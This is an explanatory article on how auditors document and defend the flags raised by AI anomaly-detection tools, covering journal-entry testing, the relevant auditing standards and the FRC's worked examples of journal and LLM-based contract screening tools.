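# Explaining what AI audit tools flag: evidence trails and their limits

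## What a flag tells an auditor, and what it leaves open

Auditors use anomaly detection software to pick out the transactions in a company's or public body's records that most deserve a closer look. The software compares each record with the others and flags those that look unusual. A flag is a reason to investigate, while an audit finding is an auditor's conclusion, supported by evidence, that an item is misstated, irregular or deficient. The evidence trail connects the two with records of the source data, the explanation the tool produced for the flag and the work people did afterwards.

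The Consultative Committee of Accountancy Bodies (CCAB), an umbrella group for the accountancy profession, runs a podcast series on ethics and AI. An episode from July 2026, *Black Box Blues*, gives a short example of an evidence trail that ends early. A client's finance chief asks an audit manager why the audit firm's new AI platform marked certain transactions as high risk. The manager can only answer, "The AI identified them as anomalous." One of the hosts (both are AI voices) objects that this just repeats the claim.

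The scene is a teaching scenario, and the written version, CCAB's *Case Study 2* (2026), describes further problems. The client is a retailer, and the platform has flagged possible problems with how some of its many stores record sales. But the platform captured incomplete data from parts of the client's accounting system. Junior auditors have begun to look only at what the platform flags, and they document their own work in less detail than before. The case study also calls the flagged transactions "findings", although nobody on the team has tested any of them yet. A better answer for the finance chief would have fixed only some of these problems.

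### Why auditors test journal entries

The people who run a company also prepare its accounts, and the investors and lenders who rely on those accounts can rarely check them. An independent external auditor therefore examines the accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are free from material misstatement, meaning an error or deception large enough to affect a reader's decisions. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the auditing standards that many countries follow. Its standard on fraud, *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. Under this standard, the auditor seeks "reasonable assurance", a high level of confidence but not certainty, so even a properly conducted audit will miss some material misstatements.

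A company's accounts are drawn from its general ledger, which consists of journal entries. Each entry debits some accounts and credits others by the same total. When a company sells goods on credit, the entry debits trade receivables (what customers owe) and credits revenue. Sales and payroll systems post most entries of this kind automatically. Staff with the right access can also type one in by hand, so a manager could inflate the year's results by recording revenue from a sale that never happened.

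Automation reduces accidental errors, as the IAASB notes, but managers can still override the system, and where computers transfer the figures automatically, an intervention may leave little visible trace. Auditors must therefore test journal entries for fraud, however low they judge the risk of override to be. They must select some entries from the end of the period, when fraudulent entries are often made, and obtain evidence that the set they select from is complete.

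### How a tool narrows a ledger down

Nobody can read a whole ledger closely. *Machine learning for journal entry testing* (Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev, 2026) uses four real client ledgers, each covering one year, which range from 3,461 to 279,975 postings.

The older way to shorten the list is to apply rules, such as selecting the largest amounts or the entries made at a weekend. In *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data*, Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues (2026) applied four such rules to an artificial ledger for a garden-tool trader. They warn that such rules often produce very long lists, and that a listed entry is not necessarily fraudulent or even anomalous.

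A detection model gives every ledger entry an anomaly score. Schreyer, Sattarov and colleagues (2017), in *Detection of Anomalies in Large-Scale Accounting Data using Deep Autoencoder Networks*, trained a neural network to compress each entry into a few numbers and then rebuild it. The network rebuilds routine entries almost exactly but makes larger errors on unusual ones. The researchers combined the size of that error with a measure of how common the entry's individual values were, and flagged every entry that scored above a threshold. Alternatively, the model can rank the whole ledger so that the auditor works down from the top until the review budget runs out. Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev study this setting.

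An entry can be unusual in two ways, and Schreyer and colleagues gave each a name:

- A global anomaly has a rare value in at least one field, such as a seldom-used account or a strange posting time. Simple rules are good at catching these. They also catch plenty of harmless reversals and year-end adjustments, and the auditors whom the researchers consulted associated global anomalies with error more than with fraud.
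- A local anomaly has ordinary values in a rare combination, such as two busy accounts that hardly ever appear together. These are harder to detect, and the researchers consider them the greater fraud risk, because people who want to hide something imitate normal activity.

Their experiment also gives an idea of how much a flag differs from a finding. They planted 95 artificial anomalies in a real ledger of 307,457 lines. Their deepest and shallowest networks both caught all 95, but the deepest flagged 482 lines in total and the shallowest flagged 19,233. When the researchers reviewed the deepest network's other flags, on this ledger and a second one, most of the global anomalies were merely rare, such as entries with an infrequent supplier or currency. Some were real mistakes, such as postings to the wrong account, but the network had flagged both kinds in the same way.

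### One entry and four questions

The following invented entry serves as the example from here on. At 23:47 on 31 December, someone types a manual entry of £480,000 into a company's ledger. It debits trade receivables and credits revenue, and its only description is "adj". A detection tool scores the year's entries, ranks this one near the top, and flags it.

If the accounts staff normally go home at six, the posting time is a rare value, so the entry is a global anomaly. It may also be a local anomaly. Manual entries and credits to revenue are each common, but a manual credit to revenue is a rare combination if sales normally reach the ledger automatically. The entry also fits the IAASB's description of fraudulent entries, which includes round numbers and end-of-period postings with little or no explanation.

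Someone who has to defend this flag, or dispute it, may want to know any of four things:

1. Which data and which version of the tool produced the flag?
2. Why did the tool raise it?
3. Is the entry actually wrong?
4. What did the tool miss?

The answer to the question about data and version can change what the flag means. The four client ledgers that Gronewald and colleagues used were exports with no timestamps or posting texts, only a marker for whether each posting had a text. An export like that would omit the late hour of the £480,000 entry and reduce "adj" to "text present", the same marker a full and honest description would get. The tool would see only a large round amount between two very ordinary accounts. It might still flag the entry, but an auditor who assumed that the hour had played a part would be mistaken.

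What a tool flags depends on its settings as much as on the data. An auditor who gets too many results can adjust the tool's parameters and run it again, sometimes for good reason. Staff guidance in IAASB's *Non-Authoritative Support Material Related to Technology* (2023) rules out some reasons, including reducing the volume of work and matching last year's number of exceptions. Nobody can tell afterwards whether an adjustment was justified unless the team kept the settings for each run.

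A log records all this. In the example, it would identify the ledger file, the number of entries and their total, the tool's version and settings, the time of the run, and the entry's score and rank. Auditing standards have their own rules on what must be in writing. A good log lets a second auditor repeat the run and get the same flag, but it can do so without explaining why the score was high. The audit manager in the CCAB scenario may have had such a log.

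### Why a good explanation does not settle the matter

The manager had no explanation of why these transactions stood out. A feature attribution method might show that the posting time and the manual credit to revenue contributed most to the score. In a worked example in *AI in audit* (2025), guidance from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), a firm requires its auditors to consider why the tool picked out an entry before they decide what work to do on it. If the posting time contributed most, it makes sense to ask who was working that night, and if the manual credit did, the auditor should look for the underlying sale.

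Even an explanation that is complete and true to the model can leave open what happened on 31 December. The warehouse may have shipped the goods on the 30th, and an accountant may have stayed late after the invoicing system broke down to record a real sale in the right year. The goods may instead have left on 4 January, in which case the company has moved next year's sale into this year's profit. Or there may never have been a customer. The first case is legitimate, while the second and third are premature and fictitious revenue, which the IAASB gives as typical ways of overstating sales.

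The ledger row can be the same in all of these stories, down to the minute and the three letters of text. A tool that reads only the ledger will then give the same score and the same explanation each time. A better explanation doesn't help, because the difference between an honest entry and a false one isn't in the data the tool read.

Connecting the tool to delivery records would help, because it could then compare the shipping date with the posting date. But the evidence would then be the delivery record, not the anomaly score. The auditor would still have to establish that the record is genuine and belongs to this sale, and a high score has no bearing on either question.

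Audit evidence is the information that supports the auditor's conclusion. For the £480,000 entry, the auditor would start with the contract, the invoice and the proof of delivery. The auditor can also write to the customer for confirmation. Where managers are under pressure to inflate sales, the IAASB suggests asking the customer to confirm both the balance and the details of the deal, including its date, the delivery terms and any right to return the goods. The auditor has to keep control of the correspondence, because a company that intercepts the letter could forge the customer's reply. A reply from an unfamiliar email address is a reason for doubt.

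If the delivery note is dated 4 January and the customer confirms the date, the auditor has found that revenue for the year is £480,000 too high. This finding does not establish whether anyone intended the overstatement. An auditor may identify or suspect fraud for the purposes of the audit, but does not make a legal determination of whether it took place.

The IAASB staff guidance distinguishes an "outlier", which does not match the auditor's expectation and needs more analysis, from an "exception", which indicates a possible misstatement. Only investigation of the exception shows whether a misstatement exists, and IAASB reminds auditors to watch for false positives. CCAB recommends that its audit firm test the flagged transactions by hand and, as a separate task, give the client a jargon-free explanation of why they merited scrutiny.

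### What the tool missed

The log, the explanation and the customer's letter for a flagged entry could all be in order while a worse problem goes unread in an entry the tool did not flag. This is the danger with the junior auditors in the CCAB scenario, and detection experiments suggest it is serious.

Gronewald and colleagues planted 4,200 anomalies of five kinds in the largest of their client ledgers. These included extreme amounts, unusual pairs of accounts and postings to accounts that the company had never used before. For three of their nine detectors, an average of 98 of the first 100 postings listed were planted anomalies, but at least 95.8 of those 98 were postings to never-used accounts. An auditor with time to check only those 100 postings would have found about two examples of the other four kinds combined. Another detector, which scores a posting by its distance from similar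 ones, found only a third as many anomalies, but they were of several kinds.

Feeding review results back into a model helped it find more anomalies, but mostly of the kinds it was already finding. On a public artificial ledger with eight kinds of anomaly, the average number of hits per 100 reviews rose from 40.0 to 68.3, while the average number of kinds found rose only from 2.7 to 3.0.

Tools that look for unusual entries are also poorly suited to detecting some frauds. The manager behind the £480,000 could have recorded the same false revenue as forty entries of £12,000, on weekday afternoons through the autumn, each with a plausible description. The repetition would have made the entries look normal. The audit firm in the FRC's example runs fixed rules alongside its AI model because postings to unusual accounts may no longer stand out if a company makes them consistently. An entry also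 doesn't count as checked just because no tool has flagged it. The IAASB expects auditors to obtain evidence about unflagged entries as well, either from tests elsewhere in the audit or from separate procedures.

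## What auditing standards require in writing

Audit firms must be able to show their work to reviewers and inspectors, sometimes years after an engagement ends. Auditing standards set out which records they must keep, and most of these rules predate machine learning in audits. Some countries add their own requirements to the IAASB's International Standards on Auditing (ISAs). National audit offices also use the ISAs. The *Monitoring Tool for Review of Financial Audit Engagement* (2025), a checklist from IDI, which supports these offices, draws on the IAASB's 2021 handbook. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies.

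### A file that a stranger can follow

ISA 230, the IAASB's documentation standard, requires the audit file to be understandable to an "experienced auditor" with no previous connection to the audit. The Irish edition, IAASA's *ISA 230* (2023), defines this hypothetical reader as someone with practical audit experience and a reasonable understanding of audit processes, the relevant standards and law, the client's business environment and the accounting issues in its industry.

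The definition does not mention statistics or machine learning. A page of network weights would be useless to such a reader. "The AI identified them as anomalous" would be little better, because it leaves out what the tool compared and what the team did next.

From the file, the reader must be able to understand three things, which HKICPA's *HKSA 230*, the Hong Kong edition, lists in the same way:

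- the nature, timing and extent of the audit procedures
- the results of those procedures and the evidence obtained
- the significant matters that arose, the conclusions on them and the significant judgements behind those conclusions.

ISA 230 also requires the team to identify the specific items it tested and to record who did the work, who reviewed it and when. If the auditor found information that conflicts with the final conclusion on a significant matter, the file must show how the auditor dealt with the conflict.

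The US counterpart, the PCAOB's *AS 1215*, has almost the same test but stricter time limits. The firm must assemble the final file within 14 days of releasing its report and keep it for seven years, while the international standards normally allow 60 days and expect at least five years. After the US deadline, nobody may delete anything from the file, and anyone who adds a document must record the date, their name and the reason. If the file doesn't show that the team did the work, an oral explanation alone cannot make up for it, even from an audit manager who can explain a flag perfectly from memory.

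AS 1215 also gives examples of how to identify the items an auditor inspected. An auditor who tests every cheque over $10,000 in October's disbursements journal need only record that rule and the journal, since anyone can apply the rule again. A selection by an anomaly model is harder to describe. "The 100 highest scores" identifies the entries only for someone who has the same ledger, the same version of the tool and the same settings. Few firms will be able to recreate all that seven years later, so it is safer to list the entries themselves.

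### What makes evidence good enough

The international standard, ISA 500, and the US standard, AS 1105, both require "sufficient appropriate" audit evidence. "Sufficient" refers to the quantity of evidence and "appropriate" to its quality, which means the evidence must be reliable and relevant to the point at issue.

Relevance depends partly on whether a procedure directly tests an assertion, which is a claim in the accounts, such as that a recorded sale took place. The anomaly score of the £480,000 entry can help an auditor decide where to investigate, but it does not directly test whether the sale took place. AS 1105 defines evidence to include all the information an auditor uses to reach conclusions, so a score can count as evidence for a risk assessment and yet provide almost no evidence that a sale took place.

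The reliability of audit evidence depends on where it came from and how the auditor got it. The PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) kept the usual order of preference. Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence that arrives through someone else. A customer's reply to the auditor is therefore generally more reliable than a copy of the customer's email supplied by the sales department.

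Under both ISA 500 and AS 1105, an auditor who relies on data the company produces must first obtain evidence that it is accurate and complete, and consider whether it is precise and detailed enough for the purpose. This applies to the ledger export that goes into a detection tool. An export without posting times may include every entry, and so be complete, but not be detailed enough to test for late-night postings.

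The PCAOB added another rule for electronic information that the company received from outside and passed to the auditor. Its examples include shipping documents. If the company supplies a carrier's delivery record from its own system, the auditor must understand where the record came from and how the company handled it. The auditor must also test either whether the company changed the record or the controls over receiving, maintaining and processing it.

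### From an assessed risk to a journal entry

ISA 330 requires auditors to perform procedures that respond to the risks they have identified, and to obtain more persuasive evidence where the risk is higher. They must document how each procedure links to the risk it addresses, along with the results. A list of flags with no stated connection to a risk would omit that link, even if the team had followed up every flag.

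ISA 240 clearly applies to the £480,000 entry. It requires auditors to presume that revenue recognition carries a risk of fraud, in addition to the ever-present risk of management override. Auditors must select period-end entries for testing, ask people involved in financial reporting about inappropriate or unusual activity in processing entries, and consider whether to test entries from the rest of the year. They must also document the results of their work on management override.

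The revised ISA 240 adds a "stand-back" step, described in the IAASB's *ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025). Before finishing the audit, the auditor reconsiders whether the fraud risk assessments still hold and whether the evidence is sufficient. If the team confirms that the £480,000 sale was fictitious, it must do more than correct the figure, because the finding may change its view of other revenue and of the managers who vouched for the sale.

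Under US rules, the auditor must perform tests of details, which apply procedures to particular items in an account, for every significant risk, including any fraud risk. ISA 330 requires these tests for a significant risk only when the auditor does not also rely on tests of the company's controls.

### Investigating the items a tool picks out

The PCAOB's 2024 amendments come closest to a rule about flagged items. They cover "technology-assisted analysis", which means using software tools to analyze electronic information. PCAOB staff saw auditors use it mostly to test a few areas, including revenue, receivables and journal entries. The PCAOB had found auditors violating existing standards when they evaluated some of the items this analysis identified.

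AS 2301, the US standard on responding to risk, now has a paragraph on items that need further investigation in a test of details. The auditor should determine whether these items, individually or together, indicate a misstatement or a weakness in the company's financial controls. Even if the £480,000 sale is real, the auditor may want to know why the controls let one person post it by hand with so little explanation.

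The amendments leave the choice of procedures to the auditor. An analysis can flag hundreds of items, so commenters had asked whether auditors must test every one or could take a sample. The PCAOB declined to set a rule. It accepts that auditors may sometimes group items with a common characteristic, though unrelated items may need separate work. In its example, the grouped items are differences between invoices and payments that all come from exchange-rate movements, which the contracts allow and the company has accounted for properly.

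Feature attributions could help the auditor find flags to consider as a group, for example by showing that sixty flags all stem from a new supplier code. The auditor would still need evidence that the new code is legitimate and that nothing else is wrong with any of the sixty.

The amendments also require an auditor who selects specific items to determine whether there is a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement among the rest, and to do further work if there is. The PCAOB did not agree to treat a clean result as sufficient by default. An auditor might match every invoice to a shipment in the company's own data, find no exceptions, and still need to examine purchase orders and cash receipts that came from outside the company.

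Two commenters asked how the rules apply when an auditor modifies the analysis after completing it. This matters for anomaly detection, where changing a threshold can remove thousands of flags. The final text has no separate rule for such changes, so the general documentation test applies. A reader who sees only the last run cannot understand the extent of the procedure if the team set aside an earlier run that produced a much longer list.

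### Which versions apply

Several of these texts are changing at about the same time. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Text | Subject | Position |
|---|---|---|
| ISA 230 | Documentation | In force |
| ISA 240 (Revised) | Fraud, including journal entries | Applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026 |
| ISA 330 and ISA 500 | Responses to risk; audit evidence | In force, with draft replacements open for comment |
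| AS 1105 and AS 2301 amendments | Evidence; flagged items | Apply to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 |
| AS 1215 | Documentation | In force, with an amended text taking effect on 15 December 2026 |

The start dates refer to the beginning of the accounting period. If the £480,000 entry belongs to the calendar year 2026, an auditor using the international standards will normally still follow the old ISA 240, unless the country has adopted the new one early. The old version also requires journal entry testing. An auditor in the US would already have to follow the new paragraphs on flagged items for the same year.

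The IAASB (2026) published the drafts of ISA 330 and ISA 500 in August, along with a draft on analytical procedures. The IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* says they include a new definition of audit evidence that takes account of digital information. Comments close on 15 December. The drafts are not binding, and the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final standards for the last quarter of 2027.

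### Whether the model itself must be explainable

These standards require the auditor's procedures, evidence, judgements and conclusions to be understandable. None of them requires a detection model to be explainable, although the two demands sometimes overlap.

The PCAOB says that its amendments do not address specific matters relating to AI. It also decided against new documentation rules for technology-assisted analysis, reasoning that AS 1215 already covers it. The international position is similar. *IAASB's Technology Working Group publishes non-authoritative support material related to technology*, from the Scottish accountancy institute ICAS, reports that the ISA documentation requirements are the same for manual and automated techniques.

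There is some pressure for standards to require more. The IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Roundtables Feedback* (2026) lists "sufficient explainability for the tool's intended use" among the principles participants raised. The IAASB responded in November 2026 with the first part of its *Technology Quality Management Guide Series*, on how firms should apply existing quality management standards to AI tools. The remaining parts are due in 2027. The guides introduce no new requirements. The FRC's guidance for UK auditors, which includes worked examples, is also an aid to applying standards.

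India's audit regulator used stronger language in a July 2026 staff paper. Business Standard's *AI cannot replace auditor judgement, flags automation bias in audits* reports that the paper says auditors need to be able to explain their use of technology where it is material to the audit approach. An auditor could meet that by explaining what the tool was for, how the firm validated it and what the team did with its output, without tracing each score through a neural network.

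The accountancy profession's international ethics code comes nearer to the model. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants added provisions on technology in 2023, and they took effect in December 2024. An accountant who intends to use a technology's output must determine whether that use is appropriate for the intended purpose. The code then lists factors to consider. They include:

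- whether the accountant can understand, use and explain the technology, or has access to an expert who can
- whether someone has tested and evaluated it for that purpose
- whether the inputs are appropriate
- what oversight and controls the firm has over it.

The accountant must make the determination. The ability to explain the technology is one factor in it, and an expert's ability can substitute for the accountant's own. This is still a constraint, because a team that doesn't know what its tool does, and has nobody to ask, would struggle to justify relying on the output. But the factor concerns the technology in general, so a firm could satisfy it without producing a feature attribution for every flag.

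In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in auditing*, Zhang, Cho and Vasarhelyi (2022) make the most direct case for linking explanation techniques to the standards. They treat the opacity of machine learning as a major obstacle to auditors using it, and discuss how explanation techniques could help meet the documentation and evidence requirements. They demonstrate two techniques, LIME and SHAP, on the task of assessing the risk of material misstatement. Both are post hoc methods that estimate how much each feature contributed to a particular result.

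This is a persuasive argument that these techniques can help, but it does not show that the standards require them. An attribution can help an experienced auditor understand the nature of a procedure, but so can a plain description of what the tool compares, which data it reads and how the team used the ranking. The link to evidence is weaker, because reliability under AS 1105 depends on the source of the information and the controls over it, and an attribution method takes the data as given. If someone at the company had altered the posting time, SHAP would still accurately attribute part of the score to the false hour.

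Their argument is strongest for the kind of task they chose, in which a model assesses risk. If the auditor does less work because the model rated the risk low, the auditor is relying on the model for a significant judgement. Someone new to the file would need to know the basis for that judgement, and a low score hardly provides one. The tool's reasons matter much less when it only selects entries that people then test against contracts and delivery records.

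### The file for the £480,000 entry

Suppose the team uses the tool to select entries for testing under the ISAs and finds that the goods left the warehouse on 4 January. To satisfy the experienced auditor, the file should contain:

- **The risk:** the assessed risk of fraud in revenue and of management override, and how the journal entry test responds to it.
- **The data:** which ledger the team used, and the evidence that the set of entries was complete and detailed enough for the test.
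- **The selection:** what the tool did in terms an auditor can follow, when the team ran it, and how scores or ranks led to the list of entries for testing. If the team changed the settings in a way that affected the extent of testing, it should record the change and the reason.
- **The entry:** its number, date, amount and accounts, so that a reader can find it again.
- **The work:** the contract, invoice, delivery record and customer confirmation that the auditor examined, and any checks on whether they were reliable.
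- **The conclusion:** that revenue for the year is £480,000 too high, with the team's view of what this means for the fraud risk and the company's controls.
- **Conflicting information:** for instance, a sales manager's statement that the goods left on 30 December, and why the auditor did not accept it.
- **The people:** who did the work, who reviewed it, and the dates.

The standards do not require the file to contain the model's source code, weights or training data, Shapley values for the entry, or a mathematical account of why it ranked above another. The firm's general tests of the tool probably don't need to be copied into every client's file either. AS 1215 lets US firms keep records on matters such as staff competence in a central repository if the engagement file refers to it, and tool approval seems comparable, though the standard does not mention it.

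The auditor may still have to record the reason for the flag. If the team checked who was logged in on a particular night because an attribution pointed to the posting time, the attribution helps to explain the nature of the procedure. If the tool's explanation leads the team not to investigate a high-ranking entry, that explanation is part of the basis for a judgement, and the file has to show why the auditor thought it good enough.

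Entries with low scores may need more documentation about the model than the flagged entry does. If the team wants to use the tool to justify doing little work on the rest of the ledger, the team needs evidence that the tool can detect the kinds of misstatement that matter there. A person flagged by a tool may have a legal right to reasons, but that right does not come from the auditing standards.

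## Two AI tools worked through by the UK audit regulator

Auditing standards contain little about AI models, so firms have to work out for themselves how to build a tool whose flags an auditor can defend. The UK regulator, the FRC, has published detailed examples to help them. Its June 2025 guidance describes a tool that picks out risky journal entries. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance*, published in March 2026, describes one that picks out risky contracts. That tool uses a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text that can read documents and write answers.

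Both tools and the firms that use them are hypothetical. The FRC presents each example as one reasonable approach, not necessarily the best. The examples therefore show what a regulator finds acceptable, but they are not evidence that such tools work.

The guidance is not binding either. The FRC (2025) said in a press release that the June guidance introduces no new regulatory requirements. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes the March guidance as codifying good practice, not as a response to poor audits. Firms may still treat it as more than advice. In ACCA's *AI-related risks in audit*, an article for the accountancy body's members, two lawyers advise firms to make aligning with the March guidance a compliance priority because the FRC calls it a foundation for its future work.

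### A tool for journal entries

In the FRC's journal example, a firm called XYZ LLP audits a listed retailer, ABC PLC. XYZ has built a tool to find entries that are unusual compared with the rest of the ledger. After trying it on selected audits, the firm made it compulsory wherever the data is good enough and other work has not already reduced the risk of fraud to an acceptable level.

The firm considered two kinds of model. An unsupervised statistical model needs no training because it adapts to the patterns in each ledger, and it identifies the entries that don't fit. A deep learning model is a neural network that learns a company's usual patterns from large amounts of its current and past data, then identifies entries that depart from them. The FRC considers either suitable and doesn't say which the firm chose. The two categories can overlap. The network that Schreyer and colleagues trained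 to compress and rebuild entries was also unsupervised in the usual sense, since it learned from entries that weren't labelled as honest or fraudulent.

With either model, the firm wants auditors to see which features of an entry contributed most to the flag. People cannot easily follow a neural network's calculations, so the firm would add a post hoc method such as SHAP or LIME. The FRC acknowledges that these methods relate the model's inputs to its outputs without describing how it actually processes them.

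The firm would train the network from scratch for each company and stop training it before auditors used it on live work. This helps the evidence trail because a network that kept learning might score the same entry differently a week later.

The tool combines fixed rules, which each entry passes or fails, with an AI model that measures how unusual the entry is. The firm therefore has to decide how much weight to give each test and what combined result makes an entry high risk. An entry may stay below that threshold if it fails only one rule, or if it passes every rule and the model rates it as only slightly unusual. The £480,000 entry would be more likely to count as high risk, because it could fail the rules for round amounts and period-end postings and also get a high anomaly score.

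The reasons shown for this tool's flags therefore vary in reliability. "Failed the round-amount rule" is exactly true, but "The posting time contributed most to the anomaly score" may be an estimate. An auditor needs to know which kind of reason is on the screen.

Before running the tool, the team checks that the ledger is complete and accurate, and that each entry includes the date, time, poster, description, value and accounts. Gronewald and colleagues used client exports that would fail this check because they had no timestamps or posting texts.

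### What the FRC means by explainability

The FRC defines explainability as the extent to which people can understand a tool's behaviour or decisions. It distinguishes this from whether they can see and understand the model's inner workings. It accepts that explanations may be approximate or post hoc, especially for neural networks, and that how explainable a tool should be depends on how auditors will use it.

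A glossary in the FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025), a study of how the six largest UK audit firms approve their tools, defines interpretability as the ability to understand *how* a tool reached an output and explainability as the ability to understand and explain *why*. People often use the two words interchangeably. For the £480,000 entry, an interpretable model would let someone follow the calculation from the ledger row to the score, while an explainable one would let the auditor say that the late hour and the manual credit to revenue raised the score.

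This definition suits a regulator that supervises auditors. Richard Moriarty, the FRC's chief executive, told City AM that the FRC's role is "not to regulate algorithms" but to regulate the people accountable for them (*AI will not replace auditors’ judgment, says regulator chief*). Separating "why" from "how" has a weakness, though, because an explanation can be easy to understand and still be wrong about what the model did.

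### When the reason leads to other entries

In one case in the FRC's journal example, the reason for a flag turns out to be more useful than the flag. The tool marks some entries as high risk because their values are uncommon for entries with the same description posted at the same time of day. The team investigates and finds that the values are correct.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose ABC's ledger contains 100 entries described as "card fees", all posted late on Sunday evenings. Ninety-five are for about £9,000 each and five are for about £300 each. The tool flags the five small ones. The team compares them with the card company's statements and finds that £300 is the right amount for a card fee.

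The flags now look like false alarms. But if card fees are about £300, the 95 entries for £9,000 look odd, and the tool flagged none of them. The team also examines those and finds they are transfers of store takings that someone recorded with the wrong description. The money is real and none of the entries is fraudulent, which is also how the FRC's version ends.

The tool had treated the majority as normal, so a mistake that someone repeated 95 times made the five correct entries look unusual. With only an anomaly score, the team would have had little reason to look further after confirming that the five values were correct. The stated reason showed that the tool had compared value against description and time, so the team could ask whether that comparison was sound.

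The firm's methodology also pushed the team to ask questions, because it requires auditors to understand why it was reasonable for the AI model to flag an entry as unusual, and to watch for signs that the tool's assessments are systematically flawed on a particular audit. A team that only had to clear each flag could have received the same explanation and looked no further than the five small entries.

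The team can find an unflagged error this way only if the tool flags a related entry. If the ledger had contained no genuine card fees, all the entries with that description would have been for about £9,000. The tool would have had no unusual values to flag, and the team would have had no reason to follow up.

The team records why it concluded that no entries were fraudulent and why it believes the wrong descriptions are limited to the entries it found. The FRC does not describe the evidence for that belief. Rerunning the same tool would provide weak evidence, since it had classified the wrong descriptions as normal. Checking other entries by the same person against source documents would provide better evidence.

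### What the firm keeps centrally

The FRC warns that too much documentation can take time away from work that would improve the audit. Its guiding principle is that records of widely used tools should mostly be held centrally, while more should go on the audit file if the tool or its use is bespoke.

| Subject | Central records | Audit file |
|---|---|---|
| What the tool does | Its purpose, the choice of model, and how the firm developed and trained it | A brief description and the tool's purpose on this audit |
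| Version | When the firm approved and retired each version | The version number, unless the software blocks all but the latest approved version |
| Suitability | The criteria for using the tool | The team's assessment against the criteria, including how it checked the data |
| Reliability | Testing and governance | Evidence of approval for this audit, unless the firm has approved the tool for every audit |
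| Explainability | How the firm designed the tool to be appropriately explainable | No separate entry |
| Inputs and results | No separate entry | The data and any prompts or changes to settings, and how the team used the output |

Because of the exception for version numbers, an audit file alone may not show which version of a tool produced a flag. A reviewer would also need the date of the run and the firm's history of approved versions. The FRC also lets teams judge whether to document every run of a tool or only the last, although the last run alone may not show the full extent of the test.

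The less a conclusion depends on a tool, the less the file needs to contain about that tool. If a team uses an LLM to research a client's business and then checks everything against the cited sources, the FRC thinks it may well be appropriate to document less about the model. Software that drafts working papers or answers questions about the firm's methodology may need no mention on the file.

Central records are useful only if the firm tested the tool properly and wrote down what it learned. The FRC's review of the six largest firms, based on information from 2024, found that all had a process for certifying tools before use. But only two set out a tool's limitations in their certification templates, and some older tools had never been formally certified. None of the six formally measured how its tools affected audit quality.

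Firms that buy a tool may not be able to get its full development history. The FRC suggests they could rely on independent assurance instead, but this may be hard to find. Esther Mallowah, head of tech policy at ICAEW (the accountancy institute for England and Wales), points out in *FRC publishes landmark guidance on the uses of AI for audit* (2025) that many firms build on general-purpose models whose developers disclose little about training and testing. Independent assurance reports on those models were not yet available in July 2025.

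### A tool for contracts

Auditors often read a sample of customer contracts to check that a company has recorded revenue according to the accounting rules. The tool in the FRC's March 2026 example helps choose the sample. It works through a fixed sequence designed by people:

1. The tool divides every contract into segments and gives each segment a stable identifier, a label that stays the same throughout the process.
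2. The LLM follows a prewritten prompt to extract passages that may indicate risk, and cites the identifier for each.
3. The tool records clear-cut indicators as present or absent. Examples are a refund term, a contingent payment or a contract length above a set limit.
4. The LLM evaluates the indicators that need judgement, using a separate prompt for each. One is whether the contract contains distinct promises to the customer, which the company may have to account for separately. Another is how much of a variable price the company may count as revenue before the final amount is known.
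5. A separate component calculates a risk score for each contract. Contracts above a threshold become the sample that auditors test.

If the LLM is unsure what to extract or how to evaluate it, the prompts tell it to refer the question to an auditor.

The identifiers let an auditor go straight from an indicator to the clause behind it. If the tool reports a refund right in segment 118-14.2, the auditor can read that segment. The FRC also expects an LLM to fabricate less when it has to cite a source for everything it extracts. However, a citation doesn't show that the model found every relevant clause.

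### A worked score

The FRC gives no weights or threshold, so the figures and the simple weighted sum used here are invented. Suppose the tool reads the contract behind the £480,000 sale. It rates each indicator between 0 and 1, multiplies each rating by a weight the firm has chosen, and adds the results. Contracts that score more than 6 go into the sample.

| Indicator | Weight | Rating | Points |
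|---|---|---|---|
| Refund right | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Contingent payment | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Term over three years | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Promises that may need separate accounting | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Uncertain variable price | 5 | 0.6 | 3 |
| **Total** | | | **7** |

The contract scores 7, so the auditor tests it. The table also helps the auditor decide what to test, starting with the refund right, the separate promises and the variable price. In the FRC's example, the required testing depends partly on which indicators led to the selection.

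This explanation is more exact than a SHAP estimate for a neural network. The total is calculated directly from the points in the table, so each indicator's contribution is known. But the explanation is exact only about how the ratings lead to the total. The table doesn't show why the LLM rated the variable price 0.6.

The FRC lists four ways in which the tool's output could be deficient, and a readable score can hide all of them:

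- **The prompt leaves something out.** The sale may be a "bill-and-hold" arrangement, in which the seller invoices the customer but keeps the goods for the time being. If nobody included this in the prompt, there is no row for it.
- **The LLM misses a passage.** If the refund right appears as "credit for unsold stock" and the model overlooks it, the contract loses 2 points and scores 5. The refund row then shows 0, just as it would for a contract with no refund right.
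- **The LLM misjudges a passage.** If it rates the variable price at 0.2 instead of 0.6, that row is worth 1 point instead of 3, and the total is again 5.
- **The weights or the threshold are wrong.** If the firm had given variable price a weight of 3, the total would be 5.8. The arithmetic would be correct and the contract would still not be selected.

Errors that lower a contract's risk score are more dangerous for the audit than errors that raise it, and harder to notice, because they can keep the contract out of the sample altogether. When an error raises the score, an auditor reads the contract and can see that the score is too high.

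### Why nobody rechecks every contract

By default, auditors in the FRC's example check whether the tool's overall output fits their understanding of the company, not whether it classified each contract correctly. They then test the selected contracts and watch for signs that the others may be riskier than expected.

The firm justifies this by the tool's purpose, which is to select a sample of contracts. The evidence about revenue comes from testing those contracts and from any other revenue procedures. The firm decides how much assurance it needs from the contract test, then works out how effective the selection has to be. Rechecking every classification would also mean reading every contract for the same indicators, which would remove most of the benefit of using the tool.

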